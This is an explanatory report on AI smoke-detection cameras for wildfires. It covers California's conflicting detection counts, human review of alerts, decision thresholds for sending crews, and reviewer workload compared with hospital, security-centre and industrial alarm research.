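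Staff still aim some cameras by hand. In *Everybody Goes Home*, an episode of Microsoft's podcast Tools and Weapons, Driscoll describes a long-held wish to drop a pin on a map and see every camera with a clear view of that point. He would now like the surrounding cameras to turn and zoom in automatically, because doing it manually is "kind of tedious" and takes time. He also says that a firefighter from Oregon could run the system without knowing California's mountains, because the software picks the cameras to look at. That is probably true for finding smoke, but local knowledge can still help staff identify what they see, such as steam that rises from the same valley every cold morning.

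Heat-sensing satellites offer evidence that doesn't depend on what smoke looks like. One of Cal Fire's satellite sources, FireGuard, updates as often as every ten minutes and has a resolution of about 400 metres, Firehouse reports. A fire ten feet across may well be too small to show up, so a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a faint plume just because FireGuard shows no heat. Newer satellites called FireSat can detect fires as small as five metres by five, according to StateScoop's *California officials highlight AI, FireSat and predictive technologies*. Only four were in orbit in mid-2026. The full constellation is planned to update images roughly every 20 minutes, while a camera completes a sweep about every two minutes.

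None of these tools can tell a wildfire from a planned burn, because both produce real smoke and heat. Driscoll lists "Is it a controlled burn?" among the questions dispatchers ask themselves. Scientific American's *AI Could Spot Wildfires Faster Than Humans* describes an early AI camera system in the West that detected a controlled burn east of Petaluma, in northern California. Burn permits are an obvious thing to check, and Cal Fire has an online permit system for residential burns, but published accounts of how alerts are checked don't mention reviewers consulting it.

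Finally, a reviewer can ask someone nearby. A lookout in a tower sees the smoke from another angle and can keep watching it, and lookouts in Alberta already call one another to triangulate. California has 217 towers left, but only about 50 have regular staff, so a reviewer there will often have nobody to call.

While a crew is checking a dust cloud, its engine is unavailable for other calls in that area. Zachary Wells, a deputy fire chief in Kern County, told the podcast that his department covers 8,141 square miles with 47 stations and about 170 firefighters on duty each day. That is an average of 173 square miles per station.

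### How many fires do California's cameras find?

Officials have published several conflicting totals for California's cameras. The California Governor's Office (2025) gave one in August 2025, and CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* gives another in a list of achievements from 2019 to 2026.

| Period | Fires the cameras detected | Found before 911 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
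| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) | Rogers, Heydenfeldt |
| Not stated, published August 2025 | over 1,200 | over 30% | California Governor's Office |
| 2025 | not stated | 915 | WHQR |
| 2025 | 3,600 | over 50% | Axis Communications |
| Not stated, published 2026 | 3,600 | over half | CAL FIRE |

The 2024 figures are the clearest because they include the total number of fires. Of the 7,553 wildfires in Cal Fire's jurisdiction that year, the cameras detected 22%, and they detected 8% before anyone called 911. Firehouse reports that the AI found 22% of fires before the 911 call, but it appears to have confused the two percentages.

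The 636 detections described as "before 911" may include a few that came just after someone called. SeLegue told Heydenfeldt that they came before the dispatch system had created a record of the incident, and a dispatcher who is still on the phone with a caller may not have created one yet.

The figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. If the cameras detected 3,600 fires, over half of them before a 911 call, there should be more than 1,800 early detections, but SeLegue told WHQR there were 915.

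The totals may differ because they cover different land. Cal OES's *Governor Newsom highlights robust investments in fire prevention and cutting-edge firefighting technology*, a 2026 state press release, says the cameras detected over 900 fires "on state lands" before 911 calls. The cameras also cover federal and local land, and the larger total may include fires there.

The 3,600 figure could also be the total since the system started in 2023. CAL FIRE doesn't give a year for it on its page. If the 915 detections that came before 911 calls in 2025 were about half of all detections that year, the total for 2025 was roughly 1,830. Adding the 1,668 from 2024 gives about 3,500, and the first months of operation in 2023 could account for the rest.

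Two other figures fit this reading. If the Governor's Office was counting the year to date, 1,200 detections by mid-August is a pace of about 1,900 for the year, and reaching 3,600 would have taken another 2,400 in four and a half months. The encyclopedia article *2025 California wildfires* gives 8,036 fires in the state that year. About 1,830 detections would be 23% of those, nearly the same share as in 2024, while 3,600 would be 45%, even though the network had grown only slightly.

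SeLegue's explicit statement in Axis Communications' article counts against a running total: "In 2025, the system alerted us to 3,600 fires." The share found early doesn't quite fit a running total either, because 636 and 915 add up to about 44% of 3,500, not over half. A running total still seems more likely. If that is correct, the cameras detected about five fires a day in 2025, half the number assumed in the false-alarm table above. Cal Fire could settle this by publishing detections by year and by type of land.

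Two other published figures probably come from the same counts. StateScoop reports that 915 of the state's cameras have AI, but this looks like the number of fires, misreported as a number of cameras. Axios credits ALERTWest with more than 900 early detections in California in 2025. These may be the same fires, since ALERTWest's parent company built the state's detector.

Even on the most generous interpretation, the cameras missed more than half of California's fires in 2025. Some of those fires were out of view, and in towns, residents often call before the smoke rises high enough to appear on camera. Agencies therefore still depend heavily on phone reports.

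### The alerts that reviewers dismiss

The only public count of unconfirmed alerts from California's system seems to come from the 2023 pilot in six command centres. Over nearly two months, according to data that the Los Angeles Times obtained, the system alerted Cal Fire to 128 incidents before any 911 call, and staff confirmed 77 (60%) as fires. The newspaper doesn't say what the other 51 were. Some may have been dust or fog, and others may have been smoke that nobody could trace.

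The 60% figure is not the precision of the detector itself, because something must have removed most of the detections before they reached Cal Fire. The pilot produced just over two incidents a day, while NVIDIA soon afterwards reported 50 to 300 events a day. The six pilot centres covered only part of the state, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. False alarms don't lead to 911 calls, so any that reached Cal Fire should have been among the 128. A higher threshold may have removed the other detections, or the unnamed first team in KESQ's account may have.

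Cal Fire, Pano AI and ALERTWest publicise the fires they find, but none of them appears to publish how many alerts its reviewers dismiss in a season or how often they dismiss a real fire. Without these figures, outsiders cannot work out the detector's precision, the reviewers' workload or how many fires are missed because of human review.

### A lookout against six machines

In the summer of 2022, Alberta's wildfire agency, its innovation agency and FPInnovations, a forestry research organisation, installed six commercial detection systems on the Marten Mountain Lookout tower near Slave Lake for an independent comparison. FPInnovations' *Rising to the challenge to detect wildfires early* lists the systems as exci, FIREBALL, Firehawk, ForestWatch, IQ FireWatch and SmokeD. FPInnovations' *The faster (response) the better* reports that, after calibration, the test ran from July to September,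 during the fire season.

The Weather Network's *Technology can detect wildfires. Do humans still have to?* reports that the human lookout had a higher detection rate than any of the six systems. The systems were on a lookout tower, so a hill blocking the cameras' view can't easily explain the result. But neither The Weather Network nor FPInnovations' public summaries give the rates, so they don't show how large the difference was. They don't report false alarms either, which matters because a system can raise its detection rate simply by alerting more often.

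The summaries also don't say whether company staff reviewed the alerts before they were counted in the trial. If they did, the result applies to the detector and reviewer together. Otherwise, it applies to the detector alone, and a reviewer who only filtered its alerts could not have closed the gap. The trial covered one tower in one season, and detectors may have improved in the four years since.

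In a smaller exercise the year before, seven vendors spent a week in August 2021 looking for smoke in images from cameras already on Alberta's towers, but the FPInnovations summary gives no results. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared cameras with tower observers in 2010. No one seems to have published detection rates and false alarms from a newer independent trial, in Victoria or elsewhere, of the human-reviewed services that agencies now buy.

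Alberta still staffs about 100 lookout towers, although a 2019 review recommended looking for alternatives because of cost and safety. Between 2006 and 2021, lookouts found about 30% of the province's wildfires. Ground and air patrols found 28%, and the remaining 42% were found through unplanned reports, such as phone calls from the public.

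## What is gained and lost by waiting for a surer alert?

A reviewer who waits for the next sweep of images gets better evidence, but if the alert is real, the fire has two more minutes to spread before anyone sets out.

### Where the minutes go

Several delays separate ignition from the arrival of a crew, and the reviewer controls only some of them.

| Delay | What determines its length |
|---|---|
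| Ignition to visible smoke | Fuel, terrain, distance from the camera |
| Visible smoke to the next image | Sweep time: one minute on average for a two-minute sweep |
| First image of smoke to alert | Faintness of the smoke, threshold, number of frames the detector requires |
| Alert to the reviewer's first look | Other alerts waiting in the queue |
| First look to decision | Seconds for an earlier frame, two minutes for another sweep |
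| Decision to a crew's arrival | Dispatch procedure and distance |

The first delay can be the longest, and no one can measure it from the images. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) compares the sites of 817 California fires from 2024 with the positions of ALERTCalifornia's cameras. About half the fires started within 10 km of a camera, and 93% within 32 km. These figures are upper limits on the share the cameras could have detected at those distances, because they count every fire within the radius as visible. Distance also makes smoke harder to spot. If each of the twelve frames in a sweep covers 30 degrees, a plume 50 metres wide fills about 1% of the frame's width at 10 km and 0.3% at 32 km.

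Published detection times usually run from when smoke becomes visible to when the detector responds, so they leave out the delays before and after. The company Alchera, for example, tested its detector on 869 smoke events in June and July 2022. According to *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires*, it detected 60.5% of them within a minute of the start of smoke and 86.9% within five minutes, and was on average almost three minutes faster than a human operator. These times don't include the next step in Alchera's system, in which a person must confirm each alert before first responders receive it. The system eventually detected all 869 events, but that result may overstate its performance because the paper doesn't explain how anyone would have known about a fire that the system missed.

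### What a few minutes cost

Suppose a fire spreads outwards in a circle and its edge advances 5 metres a minute. After *t* minutes its radius is 5*t* metres and its area is π × (5*t*)² square metres.

| Minutes since ignition | Area (hectares) | Length of the edge (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 157 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 314 |
| 15 | 1.77 | 471 |
| 20 | 3.14 | 628 |

The extra area that burns because of a wait depends on when the crew arrives, not on when the alert came in. If a five-minute check delays a crew's arrival from minute 15 to minute 20, the fire is 1.4 hectares larger when they get there. If the crew is further away and the same check delays their arrival from minute 30 to minute 35, the fire is 2.6 hectares larger.

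This model leaves out wind, slope and embers, which are much of what makes wildfires dangerous. Wind stretches a fire into an ellipse with a much faster front, fires run faster uphill, and embers can start new fires ahead of the main one. The model also leaves out the many small fires that go out by themselves, and it gives a hectare of grass the same weight as a hectare of houses.

Whether a fire escapes *initial attack*, the first attempt to stop it while it is small, matters more than its area. According to *Wildfire Prediction to Inform Fire Management* (2013), typically fewer than 5% of fires in Canada escape it. A fire of less than a few hectares may need only three to five firefighters, while one of thousands of hectares that threatens a town may need hundreds or thousands.

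*Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (Hulsey, Alderson and Carlson, 2024) models a fire as a number of burning patches. Each patch can ignite new ones or burn out, and crews put out patches at a fixed rate. A fire "escapes" when the total number of patches burned reaches a limit, such as 50. If a fire starts as one patch, ignition and burn-out are equally likely, and nobody fights it, the paper's formula gives an 8% chance that it reaches 50 patches. The chance falls to 1% if a crew starts at once and puts out one patch in the time a patch takes to burn out naturally. If the crew works twice as fast, the chance is under 0.2%.

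They then tested what happens when the crew arrives late at a fire that starts with ten patches. A weak response that began immediately prevented more escapes than a response ten times as strong that began after five units of time. After a long enough delay, even a strong response made little difference. One unit is the average time a patch takes to burn out, so converting these results into minutes requires choosing a patch size.

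Real dispatch records would be better evidence, but it is hard to estimate from them how many fires escape because of an extra minute of checking. *A Nationwide Benchmark for Wildfire Initial Attack Failure Prediction* (2026) notes that agencies and studies define a successful initial attack differently, and that public national data don't always include response times.

### When is an uncertain alert worth acting on?

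Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real. Let C_F be the cost of a needless response, and C_M the extra loss if the fire is real and nobody acts now. Sending a crew has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F, because the trip is wasted only if there is no fire. Not sending one has an expected cost of *p* × C_M. Sending is the better choice when *p* × C_M is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_F, which rearranges to:

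*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. If B is C_M and H is C_F, the two formulas are identical.

C_M is only the loss caused by the delay in reporting a fire, not the total damage the fire might do. If a passer-by is likely to phone in the fire ten minutes later, C_M is the loss caused by those ten minutes. It is larger for a fire in a remote canyon at 3 a.m., when nobody else is likely to report it.

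Suppose that on a quiet day, when engines are idle, a needless trip does 1 unit of harm and failing to act on a real fire does 20. The threshold is then 1/21, so a crew should go if the chance of a fire is at least about 5%. When crews are scarce, a needless trip might keep an engine from another fire. If that raises the harm of a needless trip, C_F, to 10, the threshold rises to 10/30, or 33%.

But days with few spare crews are often hot and windy, when an ignored fire also does more damage. If that raises C_M to 100, the threshold falls back to 10/110, or about 9%. So a shortage of crews alone isn't enough reason for a dispatcher to be more sceptical.

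All these costs are invented, and the rule also treats each alert in isolation. In the earlier example, a detector raised 100 false alerts and ten true ones a day, so each unchecked alert had a 9% chance of being real. That is above the quiet-day threshold, so the rule would send 110 crews, 100 of them to false alerts. C_F would rise long before the last crew left, because crews would no longer be idle.

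### Send, keep watching or dismiss

A reviewer can send a crew, do nothing, or wait for another look, such as the next sweep. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar choice for doctors, who can treat, do nothing, or order a test. It recommends testing only when the probability of illness lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing.

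Suppose another look confirms a share *r* of real fires and wrongly confirms a share *e* of false alerts, and the reviewer sends a crew only if it confirms the fire. Let D be the extra loss from sending the crew one look later. Watching then has an expected cost of:

*p* × [*r* × D + (1 − *r*) × C_M] + (1 − *p*) × *e* × C_F

The first part covers real fires, which the look either confirms late or misses. The second covers needless trips that still happen. Comparing this cost with the costs of sending and dismissing gives the two thresholds. The table uses the costs above, with *r* at 90% and *e* at 5%.

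| Day | C_F | C_M | D | Dismiss below | Send at once above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.3% | 25% |
| Crews scarce, calm weather | 10 | 20 | 1 | 3% | 77% |
| Crews scarce, strong wind | 10 | 100 | 20 | 0.7% | 25% |

An alert with a 9% chance of being real falls in the middle range on all three days, so the reviewer should take another look. In the earlier example, a reviewer's confirmation raised that chance to 64%. That is high enough to send a crew on the quiet day and the windy day. On the calm day with few crews, it justifies one more look if that look would provide new evidence.

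Another look is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. A guide from National Academies Press illustrates this with a heart patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would treat the patient in either case, so they would see little point in the test. Similarly, if two cameras show a plume and the reviewer would send an engine even if the next sweep looked less convincing, the reviewer has no reason to wait for it.

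The consequences of a wrong decision depend on who is deciding. A utility that might cut power to thousands of homes has a much higher C_F than a fire station with an idle engine, so it can reasonably wait longer on the same alert. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that people who face the same outcomes may value them differently, and that the thresholds doctors follow in practice often differ from the calculated ones. Fire agencies don't appear to publish either kind of threshold.

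### Waiting for more frames

Software can do some of the waiting by raising an alert only after it detects smoke in several camera sweeps in a row. How long that takes depends on how reliably the detector flags a real plume. If it flags the plume in a share *q* of sweeps, independently each time, it needs on average (1 − *q*ᵏ) / (*q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)) sweeps to flag it *k* times in a row. With two-minute sweeps, the average time from visible smoke to alert is as follows.

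| Flagged sweeps required in a row | Plume flagged in 80% of sweeps | Plume flagged in 50% of sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 4.6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 3 | 8.5 minutes | 27 minutes |

The right-hand column is too pessimistic for a plume that keeps growing, because a larger plume is easier to flag. But low rates are realistic at the start. *AI4Fire* tested general-purpose models on only 28 frames from the first ten minutes after smoke appeared. Depending on the model, they were right about 25% to 50% of the frames, or 36% to 57% when given an earlier frame from the same camera for comparison.

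Confirmation can remove many false alarms. The system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* first discards detections that have low confidence or an implausible size or colour, then requires the rest to persist over several frames. With these checks, false alarms fell from 13 of the 25 harmless clips to one (the drop from 52% to 4% mentioned earlier), and the system still detected 23 of the 24 clips of fire or smoke.

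With so few clips, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The result also depends on having video. On single images, where persistence can't be checked, the other filters roughly halved false alarms but reduced sensitivity from 89.7% to 53.6%.

The same method might not work as well on a mountaintop camera. Frames of ordinary video are a fraction of a second apart, so requiring several in a row adds almost no delay, whereas each extra sweep of the camera adds two minutes. The size filter also discards anything that covers less than 0.3% of the frame. In one collection of early wildfire images that Lostanlen and colleagues examined, the average box around the smoke covered 0.175%, so the filter would remove a typical plume before the persistence check began.

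Using several frames doesn't always delay the alert. Lostanlen and colleagues added a second model that examines a sequence of images, so they could set the first detector's threshold very low and use the second model to remove false detections. On their own test videos, the share of smoke images found rose from 53% to 58%, precision hardly changed, and the average time to detection fell from 1 minute 46 seconds to 1 minute 5 seconds. But on another set of 38 videos, the average time rose from 0.8 to 1.2 minutes, with the two-stage system slower in 13 videos and faster in one.

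### Thresholds that promise a sensitivity

A high alert threshold also delays review, though less visibly. A faint plume scores below the threshold until it grows, and until then the reviewer doesn't know that the detector has picked up anything.

Designers often set the alert threshold at a round number such as 0.5, but the same threshold can affect detectors very differently. In Sandireddy's test, a threshold of 0.5 missed 17.3% of fire and smoke images with one detector and 8.4% with the other. His alternative starts from the share of misses an agency will accept. The tester runs the detector on images known to contain fire or smoke, ranks their scores, and sets the threshold near the low end. With 999 such images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score. A new fire image that resembles the test images is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most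 a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold.

Over 200 random splits of the data, both detectors' average miss rates met targets of 10%, 5% and 1%. Stricter targets led the detectors to flag more harmless images, because the threshold has to drop nearly to zero to catch the hardest fire images. At a 10% target they flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of harmless images, depending on the scoring rule, and at a 1% target they flagged between 6.7% and 21.9%.

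With a target of missing no more than 5% of fire and smoke images, the detectors caught only about 92% and 91% of the images that showed smoke but no flames. They still met the target overall because it applies to all fire and smoke images together, and they caught more than 99% of those with both flames and smoke. But smoke without visible flames is usually the first sign of a wildfire on camera. Sandireddy plans to calibrate a separate threshold for each type of image. The threshold for smoke alone would have to be lower, which would also produce more false alarms.

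The promise also depends on future images resembling the ones used for calibration, which they may not if the cameras or the weather change. It applies to single images, so it doesn't guarantee that an agency will find 95% of fires within a certain number of minutes.

### SmokeyNet and the 2021 Pano pilot

Two projects from 2021 measured speed and accuracy together. The technology has improved since, but few newer systems have published both.

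SmokeyNet, a detector from the University of California San Diego, compares each image with the one taken about a minute earlier. Dewangan, Pande and colleagues (2021), in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet*, tested it on image sequences of 62 fires. On average it detected smoke 3.1 minutes after the first frame in which an expert could see any, with a precision of 90%. A simpler detector took only one minute, but its precision was 63%, even though about half of the test images showed smoke. Slower detectors weren't always more precise. A third took five minutes, longer than SmokeyNet, but its precision was only 81%.

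Dewangan and colleagues also tested three members of their laboratory who had experience labelling smoke images. Each saw one image from each of the 62 fires, along with the previous frame. They were right 93.5% of the time when they said there was smoke, but they found only 74% of the images that contained it, compared with 76% for SmokeyNet. Unlike the participants, the expert who had labelled the images could look at later frames, in which the smoke had grown. A reviewer checking a very early alert can't see later frames either. If two frames don't clearly show smoke, that is weak evidence that there is no fire, and a better reason to keep watching than to dismiss the alert.

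The other project was a trial of Pano AI's cameras with two utilities, PG&E and Portland General Electric. The cameras rotated once a minute. According to EPRI's *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness*, a report from the electric utilities' research institute, the fastest possible confirmed detection took two rotations after the last clear view, one for the software to detect the smoke and another for an analyst to confirm it. The system detected 60% of a set of test fires within four minutes of visible smoke and 85% within ten.

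EPRI also reports that the false-positive rate fell from about 1.6% in late July to 0.37% in early October. Neither its text nor the project's slides, *Actionable Intelligence For Wildfire Management* (Satyam, Murdock and colleagues, 2021), specifies what this is a percentage of. It is unlikely to be the share of alerts that were false, because EPRI describes the accuracy of alerts to utilities only as "above 90%", even after analysts had screened out geyser plumes, dust and industrial smoke. If the rate was per full camera rotation, 0.37% would mean about five false detections per station per day, or more than 120 across the 23 stations in use that year. If it was per image, and each rotation produced several images, there would have been more.

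The trial's best-known success was the Round Fire in northern California. According to the slides, Pano detected the fire at 1:14 p.m. and the first call came at 1:15. Waiting for one more rotation would have eliminated that lead.

### Sending a small response first

An agency can avoid some of the conflict between speed and certainty by sending one engine while the reviewer keeps checking. If the engine has a 15-minute drive, the cameras complete seven more sweeps before it arrives. The dispatcher can call the engine back if the smoke turns out to be dust, or send more crews if the plume grows.

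The cost rule shows why this can make sense. On the calm day with few crews, a full response was worthwhile only above a 33% chance of fire. If a single engine costs 2 instead of 10 and prevents 60% of the loss, sending it is worthwhile above 2 / (2 + 12), or a 14% chance.

Hulsey and colleagues found that a weak early response can beat a strong late one, which supports the same approach. But in their model, the best plan when more fires might start was to send most of the available resources to the first fires and keep some crews back. An agency that sends an engine to every doubtful alert may have nothing left for the next real fire.

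*Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (2024) simulates this approach. One aircraft attacks the fire first, and a second follows if the fire's predicted size after two hours calls for it. In the simplest scenario, the prediction came within 10% of the final size after about 20 minutes if nobody fought the fire, but only after about 40 minutes if one aircraft was already at work. A first response can therefore make it harder to judge early whether the fire needs a second. The simulation started with a real fire, so it doesn't measure how many trips false alarms would waste.

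There is little evidence from real dispatch centres. The Cal Fire chief who said his agency starts sending resources when a detection comes in may have been describing this practice, but he gave no figures for how often crews turn back. No published trial seems to have compared a small early response with a full response after confirmation.

A provisional notice such as "possible smoke, checking" requires even less of a crew, who can get ready without leaving the station, so it can be worth sending even when a fire is unlikely. It saves only the time the crew needs to get ready, a saving that matters most at a station where firefighters are asleep or the engine has no crew on board. The notice still interrupts people, and if most notices turn out to be false alarms, crews may stop getting ready for them.

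## How many alerts can one reviewer handle?

An alert that arrives while the reviewer is checking another one has to wait, and if the fire is real, it keeps growing. The length of the wait depends on how much of the reviewer's time alerts take up, which is the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the time each check takes. At one minute per check, 30 alerts an hour take up half of the reviewer's time, and 60 take up all of it.

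### Why delay grows so fast near full capacity

Alerts can queue even when a reviewer with 57 one-minute checks an hour has three minutes to spare, because alerts arrive unevenly and the reviewer can't use a quiet spell to check ones that haven't come in yet. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour and one reviewer can check μ per hour, which is 60 for one-minute checks. The mean time from alert to verdict is then 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

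| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Mean time to verdict | One alert in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |

A reviewer takes longer to recover from an interruption when working closer to full capacity. If a reviewer who can check 60 alerts an hour takes a ten-minute phone call while alerts are arriving at 30 an hour, five pile up. The reviewer then clears them in about ten minutes, because there is time for 30 extra checks an hour. At 57 alerts an hour, nine or ten pile up, and the backlog lasts more than three hours because there is time for only three extra checks an hour. Above 60 alerts an hour, the backlog never clears.

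The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that check times vary widely, with many short checks and a few long ones. If every check took exactly a minute, the average delay at 57 alerts an hour would be 10.5 minutes instead of 20. The formula also describes the long run. Starting from an empty queue, the delay at 57 alerts an hour would take roughly a day to build up, so delays in a single shift would be shorter than the table suggests. Reviewers may also hurry when the queue grows, which shortens the wait but probably makes the checks worse.

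Fog breaks the assumption that alerts are independent. In an earlier example, a fog bank in view of 20 cameras produced 180 false flags in an hour. Spread evenly over a day, 180 alerts would be 7.5 an hour, and the reviewer would reach a verdict little more than a minute after each alert, on average. If they all arrive within an hour, the reviewer still has 120 left to check when the hour ends. If the reviewer took the alerts in order, a real fire flagged at that moment would wait two hours.

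Most reviewers also have other work. If a dispatcher can work on alerts for only half of each hour, capacity falls to 30 alerts an hour. At 24 alerts an hour, each one then takes an average of ten minutes to get a verdict, compared with less than two if the dispatcher does nothing else. Similarly, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that these nurses often look after several patients at once and have to choose between alarms that sound at the same time.

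### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have counted their monitors' alerts, which they call alarms, far more thoroughly than fire agencies have counted theirs. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units during March 2013. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. The audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

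Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's channels, produced 45% of these alarms. At least 79% of the other alarms were also false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart pumping, to 97% for an abnormally slow rhythm.

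Even true alarms often needed no response. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Newer counts differ widely. In *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, monitors produced about 41 alarms per occupied bed per hour, and staff acted on 5% of them. If each alarm took a minute to check, one nurse couldn't keep up with two beds. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four units. The temporary COVID-19 units had 23% more alarms than the others, and about twice as many from technical faults such as a detached lead.

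Part of the gap between those two studies may come from what each hospital counts. The San Francisco figure rises from 187 to about 1,250 per bed per day if the silent messages are included. The type of ward also matters. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* found only 11.7 alarms per patient.

The share of useless alarms depends just as much on definitions. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites earlier studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% were false. These figures can both be right because a valid alarm may need no action, as when a monitor correctly reports a dip in oxygen that ends on its own within seconds.

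Intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms, according to the systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*. A reviewer with no other duties could manage that easily, but a nurse has to fit all other care into the remaining 65%.

### Security analysts and sponsored statistics

Security software can produce more alerts than people can read. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres. Nearly half of those surveyed received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some, in centres with fewer than 20 analysts, received more than 100,000. At 100,000 alerts a day, 20 analysts each working eight hours would have less than six seconds per alert. In practice, software combines related alerts before an analyst looks at them.

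One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", which gave their paper its title. They found that most of these false positives were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the software correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

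*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these, or two to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks, and 49% were correct matches on legitimate activity.

Many figures for uninvestigated alerts come from companies that sell a solution. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the security company TandemTrace, reports that two-thirds of security teams can't keep pace and that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. It credits both figures to the institute's 2025 survey, but the published account of that survey, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), includes neither. They may come from answers that SANS didn't publish. That survey also had a commercial sponsor, the software company Elastic.

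Other vendors also report that many alerts go uninvestigated, but their figures vary. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) reports that 40% of alerts go uninvestigated and that the average load is 960 alerts a day. Its figures come from a survey of nearly 300 people by Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites 67% from another vendor, Vectra AI. It seems safe to conclude that many alerts go unread, but these percentages don't establish what share, or how many of the unread alerts were duplicates or too minor to matter.

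SANS Institute calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would need 94 analysts. That is correct for eight-hour shifts, but it leaves no slack, so the queue would grow without limit. According to Crowley, a typical centre has ten people, and 79% of centres run around the clock. Ten people on 40-hour weeks put an average of 2.4 on duty at any moment. If they did nothing else, they could review about 340 alerts a day at ten minutes each.

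### How many cameras per person?

There is little comparable data for smoke cameras. *Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010), which covers a trial for Australian fire agencies, reported that one operator of the FireWatch system could monitor five to eight sensors. The figure came from experience with European installations, and the trial didn't test it. Germany had 178 FireWatch towers and 22 control rooms at the time, or about eight towers per room. That would fit the figure if each room had one operator on duty.

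A reviewer's workload depends on the number of alerts, and a camera may send very few. The detector that Govil and colleagues ran in Southern California averaged 0.84 notifications per camera per day. At that rate, it would take about 850 cameras to produce 30 alerts an hour. Staffing by camera count instead, at eight cameras per person, would require 150 people on duty day and night for California's 1,200 cameras.

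That number is too high for planning, because an agency has to staff for foggy mornings as well as average conditions. The FireWatch figure may be low because, besides accepting or dismissing alerts, the operators checked each fire's location and could direct a sensor back to a suspicious spot every 20 to 30 seconds.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have explicit limits on how many alarms an operator should get. The best-known guidance is EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in normal operation, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 treats about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It also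 recommends that no more than about 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms, because an acceptable average can hide short bursts of many alarms.

Much of the urgency behind this work came from a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the blast. Britain's safety regulator then commissioned a study of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries, and that study contributed to EEMUA 191.

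The limits are based on surveys, industry experience and estimates of how long an operator needs to notice an alarm, find the cause, act and check the result. No experiment established that performance drops sharply at a particular alarm rate. The upper limit is still plausible, because if each alarm takes five minutes to deal with, 12 an hour fill the whole hour and six fill half of it.

Fire agencies could use the same method, which is to measure how long a check takes and set alert limits for both the average hour and the busiest ten minutes. They shouldn't copy these numbers directly, because a reviewer who can dismiss a dust cloud in 20 seconds can handle more than 12 alerts an hour.

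### Long quiet watches

Too few events can also be a problem. During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more targets as their watch went on. Norman Mackworth (1948) recreated the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 24 times an hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch. People who alternated between watching and resting every half-hour didn't show this decline.

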